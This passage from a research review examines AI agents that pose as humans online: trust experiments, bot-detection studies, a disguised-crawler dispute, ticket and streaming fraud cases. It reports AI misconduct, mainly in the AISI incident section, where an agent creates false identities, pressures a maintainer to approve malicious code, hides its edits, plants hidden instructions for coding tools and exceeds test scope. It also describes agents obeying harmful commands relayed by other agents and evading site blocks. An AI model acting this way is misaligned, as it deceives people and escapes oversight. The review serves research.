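Some researchers have argued that language models trust machines more than people, in which case an agent would be trusted less if it passed as human. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether 18 models would carry out a harmful command. Seventeen did so at least once when the command came from the user, 15 when it was hidden in a document, and all 18 when another agent passed it on. The team concludes that models apply weaker safety rules to requests from other agents.

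The experiment does not support such a broad conclusion. One model accounts for the difference between the user and the other agent. The experiment also counted a model as vulnerable if it complied in just one of as many as 18 trials, which hides any difference in how often it complied. Most importantly, the receiving agent's only job was to carry out what the calling agent sent. It might have obeyed a person in the calling agent's position just as readily, but nobody tested this.

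*Agents of Chaos* describes an incident that suggests some trust between machines. An agent called Flux mistook its own Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code in the channel to compare itself with the supposed copy, and took about six minutes to sort out the confusion. One incident proves little, but Flux did disclose code to an apparent copy of itself when nobody had instructed it to disclose that code to anyone.

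### A taste for machine-written text

*AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, first released in 2024 and published in *PNAS* in 2025) tested whether language models favour machine-written text. The models chose between pairs of products, academic papers or films. A person had written one description in each pair, and a language model had written the other. The models tended to choose the item with the machine-written description.

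That could mean that models favour their own kind, or only that they like a certain style of writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined the data and found that models showed no detectable extra preference for their own text. This fits a shared taste in prose better than it fits self-preference, although it does not rule out a general preference for machines.

The choice also depended on the style of the descriptions, not on any claim about who wrote them. An agent could therefore call itself human, write in its usual polished style, and benefit from both. This would be harder if it also had to sound human. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5 treated typos as a sign of a human author, so a few typos might help an agent pass as human but might also make its offer less attractive to an AI buyer.

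### What the label "human" changes

Games provide a cleaner test, because the researcher can change only the description of the partner. In a trust game, one player decides how much money to send to another, who receives a larger sum and decides how much to send back. The first player profits only if the second returns more than the first sent. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) reports that most of the models it tested sent more money to a partner described as human than to one described as an AI agent. An AI agent that falsely claimed to be human would therefore have received more money from those models. But the models are several generations old, and the result may not hold for current ones.

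*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) adapted a classic experiment from social psychology. The researchers divided 64 agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, into two arbitrary groups. Each agent then split points between two others, never itself, by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. In one version of the table, column 7 gives 12 points to each recipient. Each column further left gives one more point to the member of the agent's own group and one fewer to the member of the other group.

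In a second condition, all 64 agents belonged to one group, and the researchers told them that everyone in the other group was human. They then tried to make the agents doubt this by writing in each agent's profile that the "humans" were simulated, by adding doubts to the notes it kept after each round, or both. Each column is worth one point, so the average choices convert directly into the points that the member of the other group received.

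| Condition | Average points for the other group's member |
|---|---|
| All participants are agents | 9.2 |
| Other group described as human | 11.7 |
| Described as human, doubt in the profile | 11.4 |
| Described as human, doubt in the notes | about 8 |
| Described as human, doubt in both | 7.9 |

Being described as human was worth about 2.5 points, which almost restored an equal split. Once the agents' notes contained doubts, this advantage disappeared and the supposed humans did slightly worse than other agents had. The effect varied with the stakes. In another version of the table, favouring one's own group took about twice as much from the other group as it gave to one's own, and both kinds of doubt together moved the average choice by only about one column.

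No humans took part, so the experiment measures only the effect of a description. It tested only one small model. The published prompts introduce the agents as students at a boarding school and don't say that the other students are AI, so the first row may show how the model treats an unlabelled stranger rather than a known machine.

Wang and colleagues also tested a defence, a filter that replaced unverified statements about identity in the agent's profile and notes with a remark that the agent could not verify who its partners were and would follow the labels in the task. With the filter, the other group's member received an average of 12 points even when the researchers tried to plant both kinds of doubt. The filter protects people from agents that wrongly doubt them, but it would equally protect a machine labelled "human", because the agent cannot check the label.

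In a third game, models expect different play from opponents they take for human. Each player picks a number, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everybody reasons perfectly and expects the others to do the same, everybody picks zero. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) tested 28 models in 4,200 trials, with 50 trials per model against each of three kinds of opponent: humans, other AI models, and AI models "like you". In 21 of the models, guesses were highest against humans and lowest against models like themselves. Twelve of those 21 moved quickly to zero against AI opponents but guessed around 20 against humans.

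The paper interprets this as self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that the models had read about the game and learned that people in published experiments rarely guess zero. Either way, a machine passing as human could exploit the pattern. If a large group of models all guess 20 because they think they are playing against people, a machine that knows this can guess 13 and win because the models underestimated it, even though they granted it nothing.

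### Authority and humanness

These results are compatible if they measure different kinds of trust. As far as anyone can tell, Ash took the researcher for a person throughout, but it refused to delete the files until it took that person for its owner, Chris. In Lupinacci and colleagues' experiment, the calling agent was a machine in an owner's role, and the receiving agent obeyed it. In the games, no player had authority over another, and the word "human" shifted a few points or some money.

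Agents seem to grant permission to someone who claims to be the owner, and at most some fairness or generosity to someone who claims to be human. To test this, researchers would have to vary the two claims separately. The same agent would receive the same request from an owner or a stranger, described either as a person or as an AI agent acting under the same authority. If permission depends on ownership alone, the agent should obey an AI with the owner's authority as readily as the human owner, and should grant a human stranger no more than an AI stranger. None of these experiments includes the most informative of the four combinations, an AI agent that has an owner's authority and openly says that it is an AI.

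The distinction no longer holds when a rule grants permission to anyone who is human. Suppose a company's purchasing agent needs a person's approval to spend more than 1,000 euros. If any employee can approve, anything that passes as an employee can release the money. The one-per-person ticket sale follows the same type of rule, so passing as an unspecified human helps an agent much more there than in Ash's private channel, where it helps little.

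### Simulated users in safety tests

Safety researchers have one model play a human user to test how another behaves when the user is hurried, manipulative or careless. A model can write thousands of such messages more cheaply than people can. *SIRAJ* (2025) describes a model trained to do this. If the agent under test behaves safely, the testing model rewrites its message and tries again, using strategies such as urgency, emotional pressure, technical slang and regional dialect. In one successful test, the simulated user is on a call with investors, fears for their job, and orders an email agent to deal with a security alert at once, even if the site asks for the current password.

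The message has some capitalised commands and several reasons for panic, and it reads more like a compilation of pressure tactics than like a typical customer's message. The unrealistic wording matters less if the aim is to find weaknesses, since one failure is enough to show that a weakness exists. Zhang and Yang's simulations were also artificial, but they produced an impersonation that worked on a live email account. Realism matters much more if a developer wants to know how often an agent will fail with real customers, because a list of rewriting styles is not a sample of the people who will use the agent.

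The tested agent may also detect that the user is not real. A carefully written persona should make this less likely, as it did for the machines in Inverse Turing Bench, and so should the lack of human dialogue to compare it with. But an agent can also respond to clues other than style. Both of Andy's agents suggested that the email about his stolen accounts might be a test, even though a real person had written it.

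An agent that suspects a test might refuse a dangerous request that it would have carried out for a customer, and the audit would then make it look safer than it is. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that an audit can also make an agent look less fair than it is, since their agents treated people less fairly once they doubted that the people were real. To check that their manipulation had worked, the researchers asked each agent to estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely it was that at least one of its partners was a real human taking part in real time. Auditors could ask a similar question at the end of each simulated conversation and see whether agents that believed the user was real behaved differently from those that did not.

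## Measurements of agents presenting as humans on live websites

Researchers running an experiment know which clients are machines because they started them, but the owner of a live website has to infer this from the traces visitors leave. Published counts of agents posing as people therefore depend on what the detection software can recognise, and most of the companies that publish these counts sell that software.

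### How websites classify visitors

The simplest evidence is the name a client sends with its requests. Some AI companies publish the network addresses their agents use, so a site can check whether a request in an agent's name came from the company's machines. Fastly, which delivers web pages for other companies and sells them a firewall, makes this check, and its *AI Bot Cosplay* reports that most AI bot traffic on its network identifies itself accurately. The check can't verify a visitor that identifies itself as an ordinary copy of Chrome, because there is no list of the addresses from which people use Chrome.

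A data-centre network address also suggests that a visitor is automated, since few people browse from one. But some agents run on their user's own computer. According to TollBit's *State of the AI Bots*, this appears to be true of Comet, a browser with a built-in agent made by the AI search company Perplexity, so its requests come from a home network address with Chrome's user-agent string. Zohaib Ahmed told Help Net Security that he expects location and network address to stop being useful signals within six months.

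A browser fingerprint combines details such as screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. Session behaviour includes pointer movement, typing, the order in which a visitor opens pages and, across many sessions, the times of day when visitors arrive. Cequence (2026), a security company that sells behavioural detection, says that its classification relies on natural variety in these signals and that agents are eroding that variety.

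Sites rarely find out whether they classified a visitor correctly. A bank learns of a stolen card when the customer complains, but a customer who asked an agent to read her phone bill has no reason to complain. If the agent passes as human, the site records the visit as a person's and nothing later corrects the record.

This makes the true number of disguised agents hard to estimate. As before, let *h* be the human share of visitors, *r* the rate of false rejection and *a* the rate of false acceptance. The share of visitors that the software labels as machines is

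*F* = (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*) + *h**r*,

so the true share of machines is

1 − *h* = (*F* − *r*) / (1 − *a* − *r*).

Suppose the software labels 2% of visitors as machines. If it never mislabels a person but catches only one machine in five, machines make up 10% of visitors. If it mislabels 2% of people, there may be no machines. *F* alone cannot distinguish these cases, and the companies that publish such counts seldom publish *a* and *r*.

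### What agents leave behind on a test site

Researchers can measure both error rates on a website built for the purpose. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) gave every visitor a separate page with a random address, so they always knew who was visiting. Seven AI agents, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, each completed about 1,000 sessions in which they booked a flight, shopped or posted in a forum. Fifty-six students contributed 546 sessions.

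The researchers then trained a classifier to identify which of the seven agents, or a human, had produced each session. The table gives its F₁ score, which is 1 if the classifier labels every session correctly. The last column gives the score when the classifier was trained on two of the tasks and tested on the third. The researchers did not run this test for browser fingerprints because fingerprints do not depend on the task.

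| Evidence used | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|
| Browser fingerprint | 0.82 | – |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63–0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93–0.97 |

The fingerprint did worst because it mainly describes the computer. Three of the agents had identical fingerprints when they ran on the same Mac. No student shared a fingerprint with an agent, but the students used their own computers, while the agents mostly ran on computers belonging to the laboratory or their developers. An agent working in the fan's browser would presumably have a fingerprint much like hers.

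The agents could be detected by their behaviour because none of them acted like a person. Some pasted text or filled in a whole field at once, and others typed far faster and more evenly than the students. The pointer jumped straight to whatever the agent clicked. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents were not trying to evade detection, at least in their default settings, and they expect developers to make agents behave more like people.

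The near-perfect scores will not carry over to a live site. Every visitor in the experiment was a student or one of seven known agents, so the classifier was not tested on an unfamiliar agent or a person who navigates by keyboard. Each student contributed about ten sessions, so unless the data was split by student, the classifier was partly tested on people it had trained on. The drop on unfamiliar tasks matters more to a ticket seller, which would probably need training data from its own checkout pages.

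The researchers also tested the free bot controls from Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for millions of websites. Six of the seven agents still completed the tasks. The seventh, Manus, is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably blocked it because it identified itself. If so, declaring itself put Manus at a disadvantage, as the theory predicts. The result doesn't cover Cloudflare's paid products or sites that welcome declared agents.

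Others can now repeat this kind of measurement. Wang and colleagues have released their data and code. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) presents a second method, which attributes web agents by combining several layers of fingerprints, and provides a public test site and logging tools for it.

### What developers document

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents for 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Only seven publish stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges that a website could use to identify them. Six resemble human visitors because they use a user-agent string like Chrome's and a home or local network address. Only one, ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests.

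For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documentation that the agent discloses by default, to users or third parties, that it is an AI. For 16, they found no clear statement about how the agent handles CAPTCHAs, accesses websites, or treats robots.txt, a file listing the pages a site allows programs to fetch. The open-source agent Browser Use, by contrast, advertises that it gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

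These counts are based on documents. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so an agent might identify itself even if its developer has not documented this. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. Thirteen of the 30 agents are business products that often reach websites through other companies' tools, which may explain some of the gaps.

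The index predates Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026. In *Does Meta’s Muse AI Agent try to pretend it’s human?*, Loosemore (2026) describes a test on a site he built for looking up rubbish collection dates in Britain. He asked a friend in the United States to have Muse find the dates for the friend's brother. The site has two interfaces meant for programs, but Muse used the ordinary web pages and did not identify itself as an agent. The test recorded one visit, but Loosemore knew that Muse had made it.

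Muse gained nothing by looking human there, since the site welcomes agents, but Meta seems to have chosen not to have Muse identify itself as an agent. Search Engine Journal's *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks* notes that, according to Meta's engineering post, websites will see Muse's browsing as the user's activity. Fingerprint's *How to Detect Meta’s Muse AI Agent Traffic* adds that Muse alters its browser fingerprint and suppresses the usual signs of automation. If this description is accurate, Muse is disguised as well as undeclared, though Fingerprint sells a product that detects Muse.

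### One stream at a telecom carrier

In November 2026, Cequence published figures on disguised traffic that a large telecom carrier's website had received for weeks. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* reports that the traffic began the day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent in September. Within three weeks, it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The clients posed as an ordinary desktop browser. They signed in, passed multi-factor authentication, reviewed bills, checked whether old phones qualified for trade-in and added devices to shopping baskets.

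The speed at which they switched to a new browser version exposed them. The carrier's human customers took about two weeks to switch, because each person's browser updates at a different time. In this stream, the new version's share rose from almost nothing to about 98% in about 48 hours, as it would if one operator had updated a whole fleet of cloud browsers.

The update is good evidence of a single operator, but it doesn't show whether a language model was running the browsers. A company whose staff all work on centrally managed computers could produce a similar jump. The launch date and the household errands make a personal agent much more likely. Help Net Security does not name the agent. Muse came out that month, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets*, Cequence dates Muse's first appearance in its data to between 25 September and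 7 October. That is hard to reconcile with a stream that began the day after a launch on 8 September, though Cequence may have started labelling Muse some time after its traffic began.

This method also works only on large groups of visitors. A single visitor with the newest browser version looks like anyone who updates promptly, and agents running in customers' own browsers would use whatever version the customers had installed.

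The customers had probably authorised the visits, since a thief with a stolen password would usually fail the second authentication step. Despite the disguise, the detection software scored more than 270,000 of the stream's transactions as automated but not malicious, and the traffic continued under monitoring. Cequence's published figures do not include how many earlier visits the software had misclassified as human. The number of customers involved is also unclear, because one person's errand can produce many requests.

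### What recognised agents do

Agents have little to gain from passing as human on most of their visits. In mid-October, Cequence examined 281,627 agent visits across five industries and found that 85% only involved reading pages or comparing products. In about one in seven, the agent booked, bought, signed in or managed an account.

That sample contains only visits that Cequence recognised as coming from agents. An agent that buys scarce goods has more reason to hide than one that compares phone plans, so the 85% figure may overstate the share of all agent activity that is harmless browsing.

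Infosecurity Magazine reports that, among agents Cequence tracked throughout its study, the share of visits in which they took action rose from 1.4% in May to 13% in November. Most of that rise came from a 73% drop in read-only visits. Visits with an action grew by 240%, which would have raised the share to only about 4.6% if read-only visits had stayed at their May level. New agents may raise the share faster. Muse took action on 51% of its visits in its first 30 days and accounted for 40% of all action-taking visits by agents in that period.

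### Bots that borrow an agent's name

Some bots do the opposite and pose as AI agents. In one week of October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer agent. All of them went to the sign-in page and returned errors. They came from a credential-stuffing operation, in which attackers try large numbers of stolen usernames and passwords. The operation made about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents that Cequence counted across five industries that week.

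If a site lets declared agents skip checks that it applies to other visitors, bots have a reason to use those agents' names. If the site also doesn't verify that visitors are the agents they claim to be, using an agent's name is easier for a bot than passing as a human.

Estimates of how often bots falsely use the names of AI agents and crawlers vary widely. Cequence found that 63% of visits claiming to come from Perplexity's agents were probing for private files such as keys and configuration data. It cautioned that any bot can use the name, so the figure is not evidence against Perplexity. DataDome, another detection vendor, had found in February that nearly 2.4% of requests in the name of Perplexity's crawler were fraudulent. The two companies protect different sites and counted different things, but a single attack can also change such figures substantially. In one day, Fastly counted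 about 6.3 million requests that falsely claimed to come from AI bots while looking for private files. Some 1,600 of the roughly 10,200 addresses involved sent 94% of them, nearly all from one cloud provider. A rate like Cequence's 63% may depend more on whether such an attack reached a vendor's customers that month than on what is typical of the web.

Cequence advises sites to judge visitors by their behaviour. A client that only visits the sign-in page and always fails to log in is abusive, however it identifies itself. Cequence says its behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts at one consumer brand in 31 days, and that about 82% of that traffic had scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection. The advice is sensible, but the figures come from the company that sells the analysis and don't include how many legitimate customers it blocked.

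### Cloudflare and Perplexity

The dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity in August 2025 shows that disguised traffic can be hard to attribute even when one test is well controlled. Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity could still reach their pages after they had blocked both of its declared crawlers. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) reports that Cloudflare then bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, used robots.txt to tell all programs to stay out, and blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity's service about the domains, the service described their contents in detail.

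Cloudflare says that when it blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, requests arrived from a client identifying itself as Chrome on a Mac, using addresses outside Perplexity's published range. It repeated the test with ChatGPT, whose fetcher stopped when it was disallowed by robots.txt or received a block page. Across its network, Cloudflare counted 20–25 million requests a day from Perplexity's declared client and 3–6 million from the disguised one. It removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

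In *Agents or Bots?* (2025), Perplexity replied that its agents fetch pages only when a user asks a question, and neither store the pages nor train models on them. It also said that Cloudflare had probably mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, which rents out cloud browsers, for Perplexity's own. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. By that figure, even the low end of Cloudflare's count is about 67 times too high.

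Cloudflare's test convincingly shows that Perplexity's service obtained pages that were closed to its declared crawlers. Perplexity's reply does not explain how, although the company's occasional use of BrowserBase might. The service's change of identity after a block also fits one of the signs of strategic deception that Chen and colleagues propose, because the disguise appeared when it became useful. A user's request for the page may bear on whether fetching it was fair, but the client was still software presenting itself as a person using Chrome.

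The count of 3–6 million is less certain. Cloudflare says it recognised the client from network signals and machine learning. TollBit says rented cloud browsers, including BrowserBase's, usually look like any standard browser. If the fingerprint matched BrowserBase's browsers in general, Cloudflare would have attributed other companies' requests to Perplexity, much as the classifier in *FP-Agent* confused agents that shared a fingerprint. Neither Cloudflare's post nor Perplexity's reply includes the logs that would settle this. Both companies also had money at stake. Cloudflare sells bot protection and a system for charging AI crawlers.

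Cloudflare also says its software scored all the hidden activity it observed as automated, but that cannot include requests it failed to recognise. Comet is harder to recognise because it works from users' own computers. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

### How much web traffic is automated

Figures for bots' share of web traffic differ by more than 20 percentage points. Fastly put it at 29% in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Manila Times' *Bots account for 29% of web traffic in Q3 2025, report says* (2026). Help Net Security's *Cequence introduces behavioral bot detection and biometric verification without CAPTCHAs* (2026) attributes a more recent figure to Cloudflare, with automated traffic making up more than half of all web requests. Wang and colleagues cite 51% for 2024.

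Growth in automated traffic alone cannot explain the gap. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* summarises a report by the detection company HUMAN Security, which found that automated traffic across its roughly 1,200 customers grew by about 23% in 2025 and human traffic by about 3%. A full year at those rates would raise Fastly's 29% only to about 33%. The rest presumably comes from differences in the companies' customers, what they count and how they recognise bots. Figures can also change meaning when others repeat them. *FP-Agent* gives Cloudflare's 38.7% once as the share of the top million websites that AI bots visited in 2024 and once as AI bots' share of all web traffic.

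AI agents that use a browser are a tiny part of any of these totals. They made up 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in HUMAN's data for 2025, while crawlers collecting training data made up most of it. Akamai, another company that delivers and protects websites, found that AI bots of every kind made up only 1% to 1.5% of bot traffic on US shopping sites in late 2025. These figures predate Muse and leave out any agent that the software misclassified as a person or an ordinary bot. Still, many bots are search crawlers that openly identify themselves, so a bot share of 51% doesn't show that half of a site's apparent customers are disguised AI agents.

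The bot share also doesn't measure harm. HUMAN found that the rates of benign and malicious automation in 2025 differed by only half a percentage point, which shows that the two kinds were about equally common. PPC Land presents this as a sign that agents' purchases and fraud look identical, but two equally common kinds of automation could still be easy to tell apart.

Companies also classify the same visit differently. If the fan used Muse to buy her ticket, Fingerprint's software would label the client a "bad" bot, which by Fingerprint's definition means only that it does not declare itself. Two large firms that check advertising traffic count agents as invalid traffic, along with scrapers and crawlers, according to Digiday. Cequence might score the visit as automated but not malicious. The seller's own analytics would most likely count it as a visit from the fan, according to Search Engine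 Journal's *What Personal AI Agents Like Meta Muse And OpenAI Dots Mean*.

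## Reported cases of tickets, appointments, money and computing taken by machines posing as people

Court filings and regulators' complaints show what operators took and who went without, at least for operators who got caught. Traffic measurements show only how many visits look automated. In the American ticket and music cases, neither regulators nor prosecutors describe a language model posing as a customer. In some of these cases scripts posed as customers, while in others hired people did the clicking and software only made them look like a larger crowd.

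### Event tickets

The US Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act prohibits buyers from getting around the controls that enforce a seller's ticket limits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, brought its first cases under the Act in 2021. The FTC (2021) alleged that three ticket brokers had bought more than 150,000 tickets with software that found and reserved seats automatically, had used hundreds of Ticketmaster accounts in invented names to exceed the posted limits, and had taken in millions of dollars. An FTC official said that the brokers scooped up tickets "as soon as they went on sale".

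In August 2025, the FTC sued a larger operation, the Maryland broker Key Investment Group, for buying at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster in just over a year. The tickets cost nearly $57 million, about $150 each, and Key resold some of them for about $64 million. For one Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six tickets per buyer, Key allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets. That is an average of 5.6 per account, so no account needed to exceed the limit. The FTC's description of the operation does not involve speed.

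Ticketmaster's software checked whether each purchase came from a verifiable account with its own credit card and network address, and sometimes sent a code to the buyer's phone. These checks test whether customers are distinct, not whether a person is making the purchase. According to the FTC, Key often got past them with thousands of accounts and card numbers, some of the accounts invented and others bought from third parties.

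Claims Journal (2025) reports that Key had sued the FTC in July to block the investigation, arguing that the BOTS Act did not apply because people had made its purchases without automated software. Key also claimed that Ticketmaster knew about its multiple accounts and did not really enforce the limits. Pollstar notes that Key admitted in its lawsuit to the tactics that the FTC complained of, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether those tactics were illegal. In April 2026, a federal judge in Maryland refused to dismiss the case against a reseller, evidently Key, that had argued it used no bots, according to *FTC's BOTS Suit Survives Because Law Not Just About Bots* (Koenig, 2026). The ruling does not decide whether the FTC's allegations are true.

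Elite Events, a ticket broker in Georgia that settled with the FTC in July 2026, also used hired people to buy tickets. The agency's announcement, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *FTC Takes Action Against Elite Events for Bypassing Ticket Purchase Limits*, alleges that Elite employed hundreds of buyers, many of them abroad, and exceeded ticket limits for more than 2,400 events. Software made the buyers' purchases look like those of unconnected customers. For one Metallica concert with a limit of six tickets, Elite bought 277 through 75 accounts, at $50 to $270 each, and resold them for $100 to $400.

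Elite must pay $300,000 to resolve the allegations (Sicurella, 2026, *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica*). The full penalty is more than $10.7 million, but Elite and its two owners will owe the rest only if they turn out to have lied about their finances.

In all these cases, fans either paid a reseller's markup or missed the event. Ticketmaster still received the full price of each ticket, so it may have lost little when its checks failed. The FTC has also sued Ticketmaster, alleging that it enabled scalpers and profited from illegal resale tactics. Houghton (2026) reports in *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules* that a judge allowed the suit to proceed in September. If the allegation is true, Ticketmaster benefited from some of the false acceptances, and better detection software would not have prevented them.

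### Music royalties

Streaming services such as Spotify and YouTube Music pay a share of their revenue into royalty pools, and songs earn money from a pool in proportion to how often people play them. If a pool holds *P* dollars and listeners play *S* songs, each play earns *P*/*S*. An operator who adds *x* automated plays of its own songs collects

*P* *x* / (*S* + *x*),

and if the pool stays the same size, everyone else loses exactly that amount. The operator in the ticket lottery faced a formula of the same form, and its gains shrank as its entries began to compete with each other. A fraudster whose plays are a small fraction of *S* hardly has this problem, because each additional fake listener earns almost as much as the one before.

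Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, exploited these pools from 2017 to 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), describes how he set up as many as 10,000 listener accounts under invented names. People in the United States and abroad entered the registrations for him, and scripts then logged in and played his songs continuously.

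In an email to himself in October 2017, Smith calculated what 1,040 accounts would earn. Each could play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 plays. At half a cent per play, they would earn $3,307 a day. Each account would have to start a new song every two and a quarter minutes, day and night, and would earn about $95 a month, far more than a music subscription costs.

Smith could make this profit because subscribers pay a flat fee, while the services pay out of a shared pool for every play. If the services instead divided each subscriber's fee among the songs she played, a fake account could never earn more than it cost. The services would then have much less need to know whether a person was listening.

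The services and distributors relied partly on fraud detectors to decide which plays were genuine, and Smith worried mainly that these would flag too many plays of one song. His own catalogue was too small to spread the plays thinly, so in 2018 he began working with the head of an AI music company, who was soon supplying thousands of generated songs a week. AI generated the songs but not the fake listeners. A billion plays spread over tens of thousands of songs comes to more than 10,000 per song, not the couple that the indictment claims, but this is still far less conspicuous than a billion plays of one song.

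The totals still stood out. In April 2023, family plans on YouTube Music accounted for 81 million plays of Smith's songs and 9.3 million plays of Taylor Swift's entire catalogue, according to WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026).

Music companies had suspected Smith early on. In March 2018, a distribution company warned him that one of his songs fitted the usual pattern of streaming abuse, and in October it told him that several services had reported him. A streaming service reached the same conclusion in March 2019. Smith demanded proof and wrote to the distributor, "There is absolutely no fraud going on whatsoever!" The Mechanical Licensing Collective, a nonprofit that distributes some of the songwriters' royalties, did not stop paying him until spring 2023, and his representatives then insisted that a human had written all his music. Companies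 that keep their detection methods private find it hard to answer a customer's demand for proof, because the proof might also help other fraudsters.

On 19 March 2026, Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and on 6 October Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison For Super Intelligence-Assisted* (2026). He must also give up almost $8.1 million. "Super intelligence" is the prosecutors' term for ordinary AI. The indictment had alleged that Smith took more than $10 million, and he had boasted of $12 million from over 4 billion plays.

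Prosecutors had asked for at least 46 months. The defence asked for probation and argued that the harm to each artist was negligible, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did this man outstream Taylor Swift on YouTube Music?*. An industry group, the Music Fights Fraud Alliance, replied that every fraudulent play had diluted the value of every legitimate one in the same accounting period. Both claims can be true, because the eight million dollars was spread over seven years and everyone with a song on the services, so each artist lost very little and would find the loss hard to notice.

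Smith is the first person sent to prison for streaming fraud in a US federal case. MusicRadar's *I betrayed the music community I care so much about* describes him as the first person imprisoned for streaming fraud, but Music Business Worldwide reports that a Danish court had already sentenced a man to 18 months in March 2024 for using bots to inflate the plays of 689 tracks.

### Appointments, student aid and access to AI models

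Public offices ration appointments without charging a market price, so resellers can sell slots that cost them nothing. In the visa trade that Hakimov and colleagues modelled, slots go to whoever books first, and resellers use software to book them under false names. Applicants lose by paying for a free appointment or not getting one. A script can make these bookings because it only has to check a calendar and fill in a form.

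Fraudsters have enrolled invented students at California's community colleges to collect financial aid. Aid is reserved for eligible people who are studying, and colleges have to establish during admissions that an applicant exists. Taxpayers lose the money, and real students can lose course places to invented ones. A script can complete an application form, but a college may drop students who submit no work. A language model would help a fraudster more after enrollment, because it can write the assignments.

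Computing companies also limit who may use their systems. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that rival developers had used fraudulent accounts to harvest its models' answers, which can be used to train a competing model. Anthropic sells access to programs as well as people, so the alleged deception was about who the customers were, not whether they were human. A check that separated humans from machines would have been the wrong defence. Anthropic is both the alleged victim and a competitor of the developers it accused.

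### Agents that adopted false identities without instruction

Smith and the ticket brokers decided to deceive, and their scripts and employees carried out the plan. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described AI agents that adopted false identities without being told to.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by agents, running on seven models, to solve cybersecurity challenges in simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the live internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 attempts, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same attempt.

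In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one human maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. After someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The false identities were Sybil identities, but the agent used them to simulate agreement, not to claim several shares of something.

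The episode shows that an agent may pose as human, but it is not evidence that an agent can deceive a machine that checks for humans. The agent created an account on GitHub, the site that hosted the project, but AISI does not describe any test it had to pass to show it was human. The agent also tried to plant hidden instructions for AI coding tools, but that did not depend on the tools identifying anyone as human.

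Even the model's willingness to deceive is uncertain. It is unclear how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people, according to a passage from AISI's technical paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. If it thought the maintainer was part of the simulation, it was playing a role in a hacking exercise. That is less worrying than lying to someone it believed was real, although the harm to the maintainer would have been the same.

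The test conditions also pushed the agents towards extreme measures. In several attempts, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because AISI had not thought it necessary with models trained to behave well. But neither factor fully explains the agents' behaviour, since some went beyond the scope even with the correct instructions.

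If the two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from one attempt, the other nine attempts with unsanctioned actions were among the 43 that used Mythos 5, a rate of 21%. That rate is not reliable because the attempts were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them, so one agent's decision could have affected several attempts.

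Experts disagree about how far the result extends beyond hacking tests. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Her view implies that the incident is weak evidence of how an agent would behave if asked to buy a concert ticket. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, puts more weight on the agents' repeated choice of unauthorised routes when these looked useful, and on similar behaviour in models from several developers. If he is right, a fan who uses an agent to buy tickets should worry that it will open a second account. The AISI test cannot settle the disagreement, because every agent in it had a hacking task.

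OpenAI said the conditions did not reflect ordinary use, and Anthropic called for stronger shared standards for building and securing test environments. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and says the configurations it tested are not commercially available. It says it plans to work on an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

### Speed, extra identities and passing as human

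A simple way to find the source of the harm in each case is to imagine that honest-looking people had done the work instead of machines. If the harm would have been about the same, passing as human was not essential to it. The table applies this test and two others: whether the operator gained by being faster, and whether it gained by appearing to be many parties.

| Case | Speed | Extra identities | Passing as human |
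|---|---|---|---|
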